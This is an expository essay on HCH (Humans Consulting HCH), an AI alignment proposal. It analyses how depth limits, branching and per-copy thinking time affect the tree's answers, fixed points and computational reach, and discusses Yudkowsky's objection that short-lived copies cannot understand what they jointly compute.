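# Depth limits and thinking time in trees of consulted human copies

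## The tree of consulted copies and its two limits

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a hypothetical arrangement for answering questions. A person receives a question and, before answering, may put further questions to exact copies of themselves. Each copy may do the same. This forms a tree in which the person with the original question is the root and any copy that consults nobody is a leaf.

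The name comes from *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a short post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, first published in January 2016. Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So the imitated Hugh also has a machine, which imitates another Hugh, and nothing in the definition stops the regress.

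People often appeal to what someone would conclude with more time to think and fewer blind spots, and HCH is an attempt to make that idea precise. *Indirect decision theory*, one of several Christiano essays on the website Arbital, defines the value of a possible world as how good Christiano would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". The essay doesn't specify that process, and HCH is one way to do so. Christiano offered HCH as the best way then available to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", but admitted that it had plenty of problems. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* more bluntly calls it "a pretty problematic model", though one without many rivals.

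One rival is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which defines what a person truly wants as what they would want if they had all the facts, had time to consider every option and knew themselves well enough to catch their own biases. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Epistemology of HCH*, compares it with HCH and notes that Coherent Extrapolated Volition specifies a target but no procedure for reaching it. HCH does specify a procedure, so it makes sense to ask what happens when someone changes that procedure's settings.

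*Implementing our considered judgment*, an earlier attempt by Christiano on Arbital, shows most clearly what makes the resulting judgment "considered". The person gets a few days per question, may write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and also has an oracle that immediately answers any question. Let J be the function the oracle computes, and R^J the answers the person gives with access to J. J reflects the person's considered judgment if J = R^J. This means that after working on a question for a few days, with the oracle's answers to every related question they can think of, the person reaches the same answer the oracle would have given, so more consultation of the same kind would not change it.

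### One question, two levels

Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on splitting up intellectual work, illustrates the mechanics with a multiplication problem in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes, and the question is "What is 351 × 5019?"

Suppose the tree has two levels and the question is 351 × 5019. The root splits it among three other copies, asking one for 300 × 5019, another for 50 × 5019 and the third for 1 × 5019. Each of the three sees only its own question, so the one working on 300 × 5019 doesn't know about the number 351 or what its product is for. They return 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, which the root adds to get the tree's answer, 1,761,669. If the second copy had mistakenly returned 250,590, the root would have added that instead, unless it happened to check.

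Arithmetic doesn't require a theory of enlightened judgment. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a messier problem, choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The root asks which design is more useful, which costs less overall, and what could go wrong with each. The copy given the cost question asks about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to trade costs now against costs later. That last question leads to others about interest rates, returns from other uses of the money, and how much "we" care about the near future for its own sake.

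That final item is a question about values, and it goes to a copy several levels down who may not know that it concerns a transit system. Other value judgments arise higher up, when a copy has received its answers and must decide how much extra risk a cheaper design is worth. So the person's values enter at many levels of the tree. Because every copy is the same person, there is reason to hope that the final answer is still that person's own, even though no copy ever saw the whole comparison.

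### Depth, branching and time

Christiano's 2016 post does not specify how long Hugh may think or how many Hughs there are. Rafael Harth, who later wrote a series of essays on these ideas, pointed this out in a comment on the post. He described HCH as "a family of schemes with two parameters", the human h and the time t that each human has to think, and said both should be written as subscripts.

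The choice of h matters a great deal. Christiano concedes in the essay on considered judgment that a four-year-old with the oracle would have nothing sensible to say about political economy. But if the definition is meant to capture Hugh's judgment, the copies have to be copies of Hugh. The time budget t is open to choice, and it matters too. Christiano grants in the same passage that answers composed in a few seconds would be no better than the child's. A few days give a copy time to take in the oracle's replies.

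Harth's trees are infinite, so they have no depth parameter. A tree with a last level needs two more numbers. The depth d is the number of levels below the root, and the branching factor b is the number of further copies that each copy may consult. The multiplication above had d = 1 and b = 3.

The time budget t covers a copy's own reading, thinking and writing, but not the time it spends waiting for answers. Suppose Hugh has a day, asks a question in the first hour, and the copy who receives it also has a day. If Hugh's clock kept running, the answer would arrive too late to use. A copy could then consult only helpers who finish within what remains of its own day, and those helpers could consult only still quicker ones. As Ought describes the problem, the whole tree would have to fit inside the time of the copy at the top, which would defeat the purpose of asking. In *A guide to Iterated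 Amplification & Debate*, Rafael Harth (2020) describes time as freezing for a copy when it asks a question and resuming when the answer is ready, so that every answer seems to arrive instantly.

In a thought experiment, a copy can be frozen while its timer is paused, but a real worker goes on thinking. Ought considered handing the task after each pause to a fresh worker, who would know only what the previous one wrote down. It also considered making workers specify in advance a simple program for combining the answers. It preferred using fresh workers, but both approaches lose something a frozen copy would have kept.

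Counting the copies is simple. There is one root, there are b copies on the level below it, b² on the next, and b^d on the last. The total is

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

for any b above one. With b = 1 the tree is a chain of d + 1 copies. The formula gives a maximum, since it assumes that every copy above the last level uses all its questions. (One can also cap the total directly and let each copy share out an allowance among its subquestions, as Ought does.) Multiplying by t gives the total thinking time.

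Commenting on Christiano's post, cousin_it complained that without resource limits intuition "kinda slides off the model", and proposed a concrete case with ten levels (a depth of nine), in which each human makes ten queries and thinks for one day. This tree contains (10^10 − 1)/9, or 1,111,111,111, copies, who together think for about 3.0 million person-years. Christiano tentatively guessed that this might get a suitable person from no calculus to general relativity.

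The table shows how the total changes with each setting when b is 10, counting a day as 24 hours.

| Levels | Depth | Copies | Total at one day each | Total at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 day | 15 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 11 days | 2.75 hours |
| 4 | 3 | 1,111 | 3.0 years | 11.6 days |
| 6 | 5 | 111,111 | 304 years | 3.2 years |
| 10 | 9 | 1,111,111,111 | 3.0 million years | 31,700 years |

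Depth affects the total thinking time far more than the time each copy gets. Cutting each copy's time from a day to 15 minutes divides the total by 96, while removing four levels divides it by about ten thousand. A billion of the 1.1 billion copies are leaves at the bottom of the tree, who get a question, think for a day with no help and report back. Together the copies think for about three million years, but the root thinks for only one day, like every other copy, and spends part of that day reading ten answers.

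The calendar time depends on whether the copies ask their questions all at once or one at a time. If every copy sends its ten questions together and all the copies below work in parallel, the tree finishes in ten days, one for each level. If every copy waits for one answer before asking the next question, no two copies think at the same time and the tree takes the full 3.0 million years. Both cases use the same number of copies and the same time budget, but a later question can build on the earlier answers only when the questions are asked one at a time.

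### A definition and an implementation

Nobody will ever run three million person-years of Hugh. Whether that matters depends on what the tree is for.

Chess illustrates the difference between using a tree to define an answer and running the tree to find it. The root gets the opening position and the question whether White can force a win. For each legal move, it asks a copy whether White can still force a win afterwards. The copies do the same with Black's replies, and so on until the game ends, with some care about positions that repeat. Harth notes that a tree with no depth limit could play perfect chess this way. Its answer for the opening position is therefore a definite fact, even though nobody can actually run the tree. Likewise, "what Hugh's tree would recommend" can define Hugh's considered judgment even if no copy of Hugh has ever existed. Christiano's earlier essay discusses the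 definition and how to carry it out in separate sections, headed "The ideal" and "The implementation".

One way to implement the tree is to build a small one out of hired people, which is roughly what Ought had in mind with its 15-minute workers. Another is to train a model to predict what the tree would say. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, a human answers questions with help from several copies of the current model, and the model then learns to predict the answers they produce together. The next round repeats this with the improved model. If the predictions were perfect, every round would add a level. The model would first match Hugh alone, then Hugh with copies to consult, then Hugh with copies who have copies. In practice the model only "approximates" the exponentially large team, and the trained model need not work by decomposition, because each round runs a single step of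 decomposition and the hierarchy is discarded afterwards.

A tree of hired people costs about b times as much for each extra level, whereas training needs roughly one more round. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, producing one training answer took between three and ten calls to the model, and as many to a second model that imitated the human's part. The experiments used toy problems, such as finding paths in a graph, and a hand-written program stood in for the human. However much it is trained, the model can match the tree only where there is a shorter way to reach the same answers. Harth points out that the trained model cannot match the tree at perfect chess.

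In an implementation, cost is reason enough to limit depth and time, because workers must be paid and training runs must end. If a developer stops after four rounds because the money has run out, the only question is how much worse the answers get. Shimi makes much the same distinction. Someone treating HCH as a scheme to build asks how closely a program can approximate it and whether the result is competitive, while someone treating it as an account of enlightened judgment asks whether it fits what people mean by that phrase.

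If the tree serves only as a definition, nobody has to run the copies, so a billion of them use no more computing resources than eleven, and a year of thinking each uses no more than a minute. Resources can matter again if an AI system must estimate the tree's answer, because a definition is a poor guide to action if nobody can predict its verdicts. That would be a reason to accept a smaller tree as a substitute, but it would not show that the smaller tree's answer is closer to Hugh's considered judgment. Anyone who writes a limit into the definition itself has to show that the limited tree gives better answers.

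Shimi wants an account of enlightened judgment to respect several intuitions, including that such a judgment draws on many perspectives and that it does not change without new information. A two-level tree with 15 minutes per copy does poorly on the first. It may also fail the second, because a third level might reverse its answer even though the added copies know only what Hugh already knew. The condition J = R^J rules out such reversals, but a tree that stops at an arbitrary level is not guaranteed to meet it.

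The argument against a bigger tree is that it has more places to go wrong. Every extra level adds messages that may carry a mistake or something worse, and every extra day gives a copy more time to drift from what the original Hugh cared about. Christiano saw a similar tradeoff in the versions one could actually build, where a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect that human's interests. It is unclear whether this tradeoff exists in the definition, where capability is not a constraint. If it does, a shallow tree of copies that think only briefly could be the safer account of what Hugh would want. Otherwise, the limits only remove the reflection that the definition was supposed to supply.

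## What changes when the tree has a last level

A tree that stops at a fixed level always has an answer, while a tree without a last level can have none, or several with no basis for choosing among them. This is a reason to put a depth limit into the definition even if the amount of computation doesn't matter.

### Working up from the leaves

A leaf is a copy of Hugh with a question, a day to think and nobody to consult. Suppose Hugh always writes the same thing when given the same question in the same conditions, and a copy who runs out of time returns a blank page. Then every question q that a leaf could receive has a definite answer. Let A₀ be the list of these answers, so A₀(q) is what the leaf writes in reply to q.

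A copy one level up is Hugh with a question, a day, and A₀ to consult. The question determines what he asks first, A₀ determines the reply, and the reply determines what he does next. So his final answer, A₁(q), is definite too. In general,

A_k(q) = what Hugh writes on question q when A_(k−1) answers his queries.

If A_(k−1) is definite, so is A_k, and by induction a tree of depth d gives exactly one answer, A_d(q).

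If what Hugh writes is partly random, A₀(q) is a probability distribution over answers. Each reply a copy receives is a fresh draw from the distribution one level down, and the same induction shows that the root's answer has one definite distribution. The argument holds no matter how well or badly Hugh answers questions.

### Trees that never end

The induction needs a base case. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Christiano's post, asked how the recursion ends without one. If the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect imitation of Hugh must do the same, and so must the next imitation. If the real Hugh doesn't ask, the machine is never used.

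Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some strategies fail this way. A Hugh who passes every question on unchanged builds "an infinite tower that never does any work". But Hugh can respond differently to different questions. Vaniver gave the example of a mathematical conjecture that Hugh could prove if he had three lemmas. Hugh asks a separate copy for each lemma. The copy working on the first lemma asks for three smaller ones, and the copy who gets the first of those proves it without further help. The tree ends because Hugh splits up only the questions he can't answer himself.

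Language models that call themselves on subtasks have the same problem. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) define such a model's output as the answer its top-level call returns. If that call, or any call it depends on, never finishes, the output is undefined. They cap the number of steps in their experiments.

If Hugh passes a question on unchanged, HCH as a process never finishes and gives no answer. The condition J = R^J, which Christiano used to define considered judgment, has a different problem. It is an equation, so nothing has to finish, and it only requires a complete list of answers to be consistent with itself. When Hugh simply repeats the oracle's answer, "yes" and "no" both satisfy the equation, so it doesn't determine which one he gives.

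This can happen without anyone being lazy. Suppose Hugh has to judge whether a witness is honest, and decides that the answer depends on whether the witness's diary is genuine. When he is asked about the diary, he decides that the answer depends on whether the witness is honest. The answers "honest" and "genuine" are consistent with each other, and so are "dishonest" and "forged". Even someone who knew everything about Hugh could not tell which pair is his considered judgment.

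cousin_it raised a nastier possibility in the same comments, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same text. A list with that text as the answer to every question could be perfectly self-consistent. Christiano accepted the general point. If chains of questions need not end, then HCH "isn't uniquely defined even once you specify H", and there is a class of solutions. If one of them is bad, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and Christiano would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

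A last level does part of that work. In a bounded tree, a universal answer can't be there merely because it is consistent with itself. Some copy has to write it before any copy has received it as an answer. (Whether copies would ever write such things is a question about manipulation, which comes later.)

### Tables that settle or cycle

If messages have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and all of Hugh's answers can be pictured as a lookup table T with one entry for each message he could receive. Now suppose Hugh answers every possible message in turn, with free access to T and starting afresh each time. His answers make up a new table, F(T).

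Adding a level to a bounded tree means applying F once more, because A_k = F(A_(k−1)). A table T is self-consistent if F leaves it unchanged, F(T) = T, which is the same condition as J = R^J.

If Hugh is deterministic, F always turns the same table into the same result. There are only finitely many tables, so applying F repeatedly must eventually produce a table that has already appeared, and the sequence repeats from there. It either settles on a single table, so that further levels change nothing, or cycles through several tables forever. The sequence may take an astronomical number of levels to start repeating.

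The questions about the witness and the diary show both outcomes. Two yes-or-no questions have four possible tables of answers, and F swaps the two entries in a table. If a lone Hugh would answer yes to both questions, the answers are yes at every depth. But if he would trust the witness and doubt the diary, a tree of depth one gives the opposite answers, a tree of depth two gives his original answers, and the answers keep alternating with each added level.

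In other cases there is no consistent answer. Suppose Hugh asks whether he should give his savings away this year or wait. Each copy passes the question on and then considers the reply. Hugh finds objections more persuasive than arguments, so he recommends the opposite of whatever the reply recommends. On his own, he would say "give now".

| Depth | Answer from below | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|
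| 0 | none | give now |
| 1 | give now | wait |
| 2 | wait | give now |
| 3 | give now | wait |
| 9 | give now | wait |
| 10 | wait | give now |

Trees of even depth output "give now" and trees of odd depth output "wait". Hugh would get "wait" from cousin_it's ten-level tree, which has depth nine, and "give now" if the tree had an eleventh level. Each tree has one definite answer, as the induction showed, but the answer depends on somebody's choice of d, so it isn't stable in the way a considered judgment should be.

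Some questions make the answers alternate from level to level even if Hugh is perfectly honest and not contrary. One example is "Will the copy you consult answer no to this very question?" A leaf consults nobody, so it truthfully answers no. The copy above it receives that no and truthfully answers yes, and the next one up truthfully answers no. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, studies a related difficulty with oracles that report the probability of future events, where people who learn the answer and act on it can change the probability they asked about.

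A little randomness changes the picture. Suppose Hugh reverses the advice he receives nine times out of ten and otherwise repeats it. Let p_k be the chance that a tree of depth k says "give now". Then

p_k = 0.9(1 − p_(k−1)) + 0.1p_(k−1) = 0.9 − 0.8p_(k−1).

Starting from p₀ = 1, the next values are 0.1, 0.82, 0.244 and 0.705. The swings shrink by a fifth with every level. The chance is 0.43 at depth nine and 0.55 at depth ten, so adding a level no longer changes it much. The values approach one half, the only probability that stays the same from one level to the next.

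A probability of one half is also self-consistent for the Hugh who always reverses, since 1 − ½ = ½, but adding levels would never get him there from a definite "give now". *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses randomized answers in a similar way, for oracles that answer questions about machines with access to the same oracle. A coin toss may accurately reflect Hugh's divided mind, but it isn't much use to him as advice.

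Many questions have none of these problems. If every chain of subquestions starting from q ends within k levels, then every tree of depth k or more and every self-consistent table give the same answer to q. (The proof is again by induction, starting from the questions that Hugh answers without help.) A third level would not change the multiplication of 351 by 5019, because the copy who gets 300 × 5019 has nothing to ask. The last level changes an answer only if some copy there would otherwise have consulted another copy.

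### What a leaf is told

Kennaway also asked whether the last Hugh knows that he is last, and how he could act differently from the Hugh above him if the two are identical. They can act differently because they are the same person in different situations, since only the Hugh above has helpers.

Whether the leaf knows in advance that his subquestions will come back blank is a design choice that affects the answers. A leaf who knows can spend the whole day on the question. One who doesn't might spend the morning carefully dividing it into ten parts, only to get ten blank replies. He can recover if he has a day, but if he has only 15 minutes, he may have no time left to recover.

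The obvious fix is to tell every copy how many levels lie below it. A copy with eight levels below can delegate a question as broad as the running costs of a transit system, while a copy with one level left should ask only what a Hugh working alone can finish. Hugh's answer then depends on his place in the tree as well as on the question. Each level therefore has its own list of answers, whereas the original definition had a single list that Hugh produced by consulting that same list. Telling copies their level also weakens the guarantee about questions that need little help, because a copy who knows that eight levels are available may decide to use them.

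A leaf could also be told what its question is for. Yang and colleagues describe a variant of their model in which every call sees the original problem before its own subtask. In the transit example, the copy asked how much "we" care about the near future would then know that the subject was trains, though reading about them would take some of its time.

### Other ways to stop

A tree can also be made to end without a fixed last level. Kennaway suggested that Hugh should resolve to ask only questions that are "smaller" than the one he received, under some ordering in which questions can't keep getting smaller forever. In chess, size could be the number of moves left, and in arithmetic, the number of digits. But nobody has a measure of size for questions like how much the near future matters for its own sake, and arguing about such a question often leads to a bigger one.

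Kennaway doubted that this rule would gain anything, since the tree would only reach the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. That seems right for a Hugh with unlimited time and a perfect memory, but the actual Hugh has one day and can't do a thousand days' work in it, however carefully he orders his questions.

A countdown avoids the problem of measuring a question's size. The root attaches a number to each question, every copy lowers it by one when asking something further, and a copy who receives a zero answers alone. The number falls even if the questions don't get smaller. If the machinery enforces the count, the result is a tree with a last level in which each copy knows how many levels remain. If Hugh keeps the count as a policy, he can choose a larger number for a harder question, but the tree ends only if every copy follows the policy.

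Vaniver proposed that Hugh pass along something more informative, either how finely the question has already been divided or the whole chain of questions that led to it. The copy examining the diary would then see that someone was trying to find out about the witness, and would know not to ask about the witness again. A stuck copy could report that it had made no progress instead of sending the question round again.

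Stopping at random guarantees that the tree ends only if few enough questions get through. Suppose each question gets through with probability c and otherwise comes back blank. If every copy asks one question, the chain is certain to end for any c below 1. If every copy asks ten, an average of 10c get through, and the tree can grow for ever when c is above 0.1. Setting c at 0.09 guarantees an end, but the average tree then has only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 copies, compared with 1.1 billion in cousin_it's tree.

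Drawing one depth at random for the whole tree works better. If each further level exists with probability 0.9, the depth is always finite and averages nine. The Hugh who always reverses himself would then say "give now" with probability 1/1.9, or about 53 percent. This is close to the even split that describes him best, and the answer no longer depends on whether somebody picked an odd number. However, the definition must allow a distribution as its output, and the choice of 0.9 is still arbitrary.

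### How far each level reaches

The last level makes the answer definite, but it also limits which questions the tree can answer correctly. Complexity theory gives a rough way to measure that limit.

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources they need grow with n, the length of the question. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. EXP contains those it can solve in time that grows exponentially with a power of n. Each class contains the one before it, and EXP has been proved strictly larger than P.

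*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applied these classes to a scheme in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, with a polynomial-time algorithm standing in for the human. Evan Hubinger's 2020 post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* extended the analysis to HCH. It makes the strong assumptions that the human can reliably solve every problem in P and nothing harder, that the trained model can be as powerful as necessary, and that the human can consult it freely during training. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, the human could follow some strategy that would make a perfectly trained model always answer correctly, even if the human cannot check the result.

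For copies who exchange ordinary text and whose time is polynomial in the length of the original question, the reach of the tree depends on how its depth grows:

| Depth | Problems the tree can solve |
|---|---|
| Fixed, however long the question | P |
| Polynomial in n | PSPACE |
| Up to exponential in n | EXP |

The first row holds because a copy with polynomial time can ask only polynomially many questions. A tree with a fixed number of levels therefore has only polynomially many copies, and one ordinary computer could do all their work in polynomial time. By contrast, Irving and colleagues show that each extra round of debate takes the scheme one step up the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes. The debaters can do this because they are assumed to find the best argument among exponentially many, while Hugh has to ask about the possibilities one at a time.

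At polynomial depth the number of copies can be exponential, but the tree still needs little memory. One can run the root until it asks its first question, put its notes aside, run the helper until it asks a question, and so on down to a leaf. When a copy finishes, only its answer has to stay. The stored notes therefore always belong to a single branch, so cousin_it's tree of 1.1 billion copies never needs more than ten sets of notes. Yang and colleagues' models run this way, with one active call and a stack of suspended ones. A tree of polynomial depth can also work out who wins any game that lasts polynomially many moves, by asking about each move in turn. Finding the winner of such a game is the typical kind of PSPACE problem.

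Hubinger's first proof uses a very different tree, a chain with no branching. Each copy receives a full description of a simple computer in the middle of a calculation, carries out one step by hand, and asks the next copy what the computer will output from there. The copy who sees the computer stop reports the result, and the others pass it back up. The proof reaches PSPACE because the description has to fit into a message, which limits the computer's memory, while the chain may be exponentially long.

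About a week later, Hubinger improved the result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. ("Weak" here means that copies exchange only ordinary text.) In the new strategy, a copy is asked either for the computer's state and the symbol it is reading after step i, or for the symbol j places away, but never for the whole memory. The copy answers by asking two or three questions of the same kind about step i − 1. Copies can answer questions about step 0 without help. Even when i is exponentially large, it has only polynomially many digits, so it fits easily into a message.

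Following a computer for 1,000 steps takes more than 2^1000 copies, because each copy above the bottom level asks at least two questions. Yet the copies ask only about a million different questions. Yang and colleagues find much the same for models that call themselves. Deep recursion lets a model with a small context window solve problems that take exponential time, but the recursion may also have to be exponentially deep, and a model that doesn't store earlier answers may repeat a lot of work.

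EXP is also the upper limit for text-only trees in which every chain of questions ends, because a computer could fill in the lookup table in exponential time. To solve problems beyond EXP, copies need pointers, which are short references to texts of any length. Hubinger shows that with pointers, HCH can solve every problem that a computer can solve. Christiano's guess about getting from no calculus to general relativity in ten levels also assumed pointers.

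We can learn more about depth than about Hugh from these results. A real person has a fixed day, not a time budget that grows with the question. He can finish a small sudoku, even though sudoku gets hard very quickly as the grid grows, but he can't alphabetize a national census, even though sorting counts as easy. The proofs also require all those 2^1000 copies to follow instructions without error. Still, they show that a last level restricts the tree in ways that even flawless copies could not always work around.

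### Depth and serial length

Even a tree of depth one can contain a long line of thought if the root consults its helpers one after another. Suppose the root and each helper have a day of working time, and the root needs five minutes to read a helper's notes and forward them to a fresh copy with a request to continue. The root can do this 288 times, so the last helper builds on 287 days of earlier work. If the root instead sent all 288 questions at once, the tree would finish in two days rather than 289, but no helper could build on another's work.

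Hubinger's chain could run the same way. Instead of each copy calling the next, the root could collect the description after every step and hand it to a new helper, which would reduce the depth from the number of steps to one. This wouldn't work for exponentially long calculations, because the root wouldn't have time to do all the forwarding.

A depth limit does not by itself rule out long reflection. A shallow tree can pursue one line of thought for most of a year if the notes contain everything the next copy needs and the root has time to pass them on. But it can't let each of the 288 helpers start a long investigation of its own. Time and depth partly substitute for each other, because a root with 15 minutes could forward the notes only three times.

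In debate, the human's time matters much less. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to inspect only a number of transcript bits proportional to the logarithm of n. But the debaters find those bits for the judge, and in Hugh's tree that work would fall to more copies of Hugh.

### Questions that need more levels

Some questions have no checkable tree within a given depth, however cleverly they are decomposed. In a checkable tree, a lone Hugh can settle every question at the bottom, and every copy above can see that its own answer follows from the answers it received. A tree of depth nine that looks for a forced win in chess gets nine moves into the game, counting both sides. The copies at the bottom then have to judge who is winning from a position in the middle of the opening. A longer day would only improve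 their guesses.

There might be a shortcut, since a symmetry argument sometimes settles a game without any search. It is hard to prove that a particular question has no such shortcut, but proofs exist for whole families of questions. Because EXP is strictly larger than P, there are problems on which every strategy fails for some inputs if the copies have polynomial time and the tree has any fixed number of levels.

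Some unanswerable questions don't count against the depth limit. If Hugh asks what his grandmother dreamed on the night of her tenth birthday, and she never told anyone, no number of levels will help. The right answer is that nobody can know, and Hugh can say so without consulting anyone.

Nobody knows how many levels it takes to break a question of value, such as "how much do we care about the near future for its own sake?", into pieces that Hugh could settle alone, or whether it can be broken up that way at all. If it can't, then the answer from any tree with a depth limit depends on how some copy at a leaf judges a hard question without help, in whatever time it has.

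## What one copy can do in minutes, hours or days

A copy with a time budget of 15 minutes must spend part of it reading its question, reading whatever its helpers send back, and writing an answer that makes sense to someone who saw none of its work. It can think about the problem only in the time that remains, and a short budget may leave very little.

### Reading, thinking and writing

If a copy spends r of its time budget t on reading and writing, it thinks for t − r. N copies think for N(t − r) out of a total of Nt, so the share of time spent thinking is 1 − r/t, however many copies there are.

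Suppose r is ten minutes. A four-level tree in which every copy consults ten others has 1,111 copies. With 15 minutes each, they use 278 hours in total but think for about 93 of them. Thirty-five copies with eight hours each use about the same total and think for about 274 hours. The table varies the number of copies while keeping the total near 278 hours.

| Time per copy | Copies | Total hours | Hours of thinking |
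|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 1,389 | 278 | 46 |
| 15 minutes | 1,111 | 278 | 93 |
| 30 minutes | 556 | 278 | 185 |
| 1 hour | 278 | 278 | 232 |
| 8 hours | 35 | 280 | 274 |
| 1 day | 12 | 288 | 286 |

Raising each copy's budget from 15 minutes to an hour recovers 139 hours of thinking, while raising it from eight hours to a day recovers almost nothing. If overhead were the only drawback of a short budget, Hugh would hardly need more than a working day. But the 93 hours in the second row are split into 1,111 pieces of five minutes each, so no copy has time to work out an idea that takes six minutes.

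Giving every copy ten minutes is also a simplification. A leaf only reads one question and writes one answer, while a copy with helpers must also write a question to each of them and read each reply. Suppose the leaf's reading and writing take five minutes and each helper adds two. A copy with ten helpers then needs 25 minutes before any thinking, so the tree of 1,111 copies can't run with 15 minutes per copy. A copy with three helpers needs 11 minutes, which leaves four of the 15 for thinking.

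A short time budget makes the tree narrow, and a narrow tree has to be deep to be large. A tree with three helpers per copy needs a depth of seven to reach a thousand leaves, while a tree with ten helpers per copy needs a depth of three. A shallow tree of short-lived copies is therefore small. With three helpers per copy and a depth of three, it has 40 copies in total.

Reading can also take far longer than ten minutes. For *TasteVal*, a test of skill at designing AI experiments and interpreting the results, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) recruited 24 experts with research experience directly related to their tasks, and still paid each one to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. A copy could do that much reading in a day and have time left over, but not in an hour.

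### Yudkowsky's challenge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises this limit on learning in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He imagines copies of someone who is smart but knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for at most one day in total, which is long enough to learn algebra. He asks how a system of such copies would get to the point of inventing Hessian-free optimization.

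Hessian-free optimization is a method for training neural networks, which means adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. The simplest training methods use only the slope, or how the error changes as each weight changes. Hessian-free optimization also uses curvature, or how the slope itself changes. The full table of curvatures, called the Hessian, has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights has a table with a trillion entries. To avoid writing out the whole table, the method computes only the table's effect on one direction at a time, which takes much less computation.

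Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization as his example because it has no obvious everyday metaphor. One can explain a second derivative to a beginner as acceleration, but he doubted that any comparison would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. He thought such a person was even less likely to invent the comparison.

Under the challenge, the copies also may not simply operate a Turing machine, a basic model of a computer, that runs some other intelligence. This rules out the strategy in Hubinger's proofs, where copies work through a computer's steps by hand. With enough levels, they could run a program that invents Hessian-free optimization without any of them learning calculus. Yudkowsky compared copies in that position to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

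Yudkowsky cared about this because he thinks a person's good intentions only apply to what the person understands. Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other copies, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about someone who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules without understanding a word. If one of the answers is a dinner order, it has nothing to do with what the person in the room likes to eat. Similarly, if a plan depends on calculus and no copy of Hugh knows calculus, no copy can tell whether it's a good plan.

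In the MIRI exchange, Christiano replied that he didn't assume a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. He thought systems go wrong when something in them optimizes for the wrong thing, and he wanted to combine copies in ways that avoid this. He agreed that well-meaning copies could still carry out harmful optimization, and that a tree can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. But he expected that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers. He thought the approach could do things that looked even harder to him than Hessian-free optimization, and he proposed experiments to find out.

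Christiano's point about optimization explains why the tree might be harmless, but not how the copies would come to understand what they are doing. That understanding matters more if the tree is supposed to define Hugh's considered judgment, because it is hard to call even a harmless answer his judgment if no copy of him ever understood it.

Yudkowsky objects to how briefly each copy runs, not to how many copies there are. He wrote that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos would somewhat ease the difficulty, and that he believed it "could do nice things". He attributed the one-day limit to the training scheme, because nobody could collect enough examples if each one took a person a month. A definition doesn't need examples, so it could allow each copy a month.

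### From no calculus to general relativity

Christiano once guessed that cousin_it's ten-level tree, with one day for each copy, might go from no calculus to general relativity. He added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it wasn't sure how optimistic to be, since a day isn't long enough even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level of the tree.

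General relativity describes gravity as the curvature of space and time. To follow it, a student needs ordinary calculus, then multivariable calculus, then the geometry of curved spaces, each building on the one before. The copies in the tree have three million person-years in total, but each has at most a day to learn any of this.

The copies in a large tree can help by writing better lessons. If a chapter on derivatives takes Hugh ten hours, they can rewrite it until it takes him three. But he still has to work through the exercises at his own speed. If the best possible course would take him 200 hours, a copy with one day could finish only about an eighth of it, however many other copies helped.

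Christiano has described the remaining problem using a tree that has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, when Hugh has never encountered calculus. The most natural approaches need at least one copy who understands the theory. If nothing Hugh could read in a day would teach him the theory, the understanding has to be spread over many copies, who must still write individual sentences that explain it correctly. Christiano said this "sounds like a hard problem". He hadn't described a solution, so his guess about cousin_it's tree looks like a hope that one exists.

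In the LessWrong comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one defender of the approach argued that people can divide up anything they can write down formally. One copy could keep track of condition A and another of condition B, while a third reasons about "the theory that satisfies both" without knowing the details of either. The commenter saw intuition as mainly a faster way to reach conclusions that people could also reach by following the formal rules.

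This seems right for checking a proof, where each line follows from earlier lines by a rule. It is less clear how a copy would decide which theory is worth writing down. The defender also recognized that Yudkowsky's worry returns in a new form, because someone who only manipulates symbols can't easily tell whether a theory just makes predictions or does something harmful. The defender proposed splitting up that check as well.

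In the same discussion, a supporter saw a good chance that people could learn, with moderate training, to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without acting as "human transistors". The supporter expected good demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, the supporter reported reasonable progress on physics questions, which were easier, but admitted that the progress was much slower than hoped.

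### A threshold of ability

Christiano's optimism depends on there being a threshold above which enough copies can match anything that one person could do with more time. Below it, adding copies eventually stops helping. Computers have a threshold like this. A machine that can only add will never play chess, but a very simple computer with enough memory can run any program that a supercomputer can run, only more slowly.

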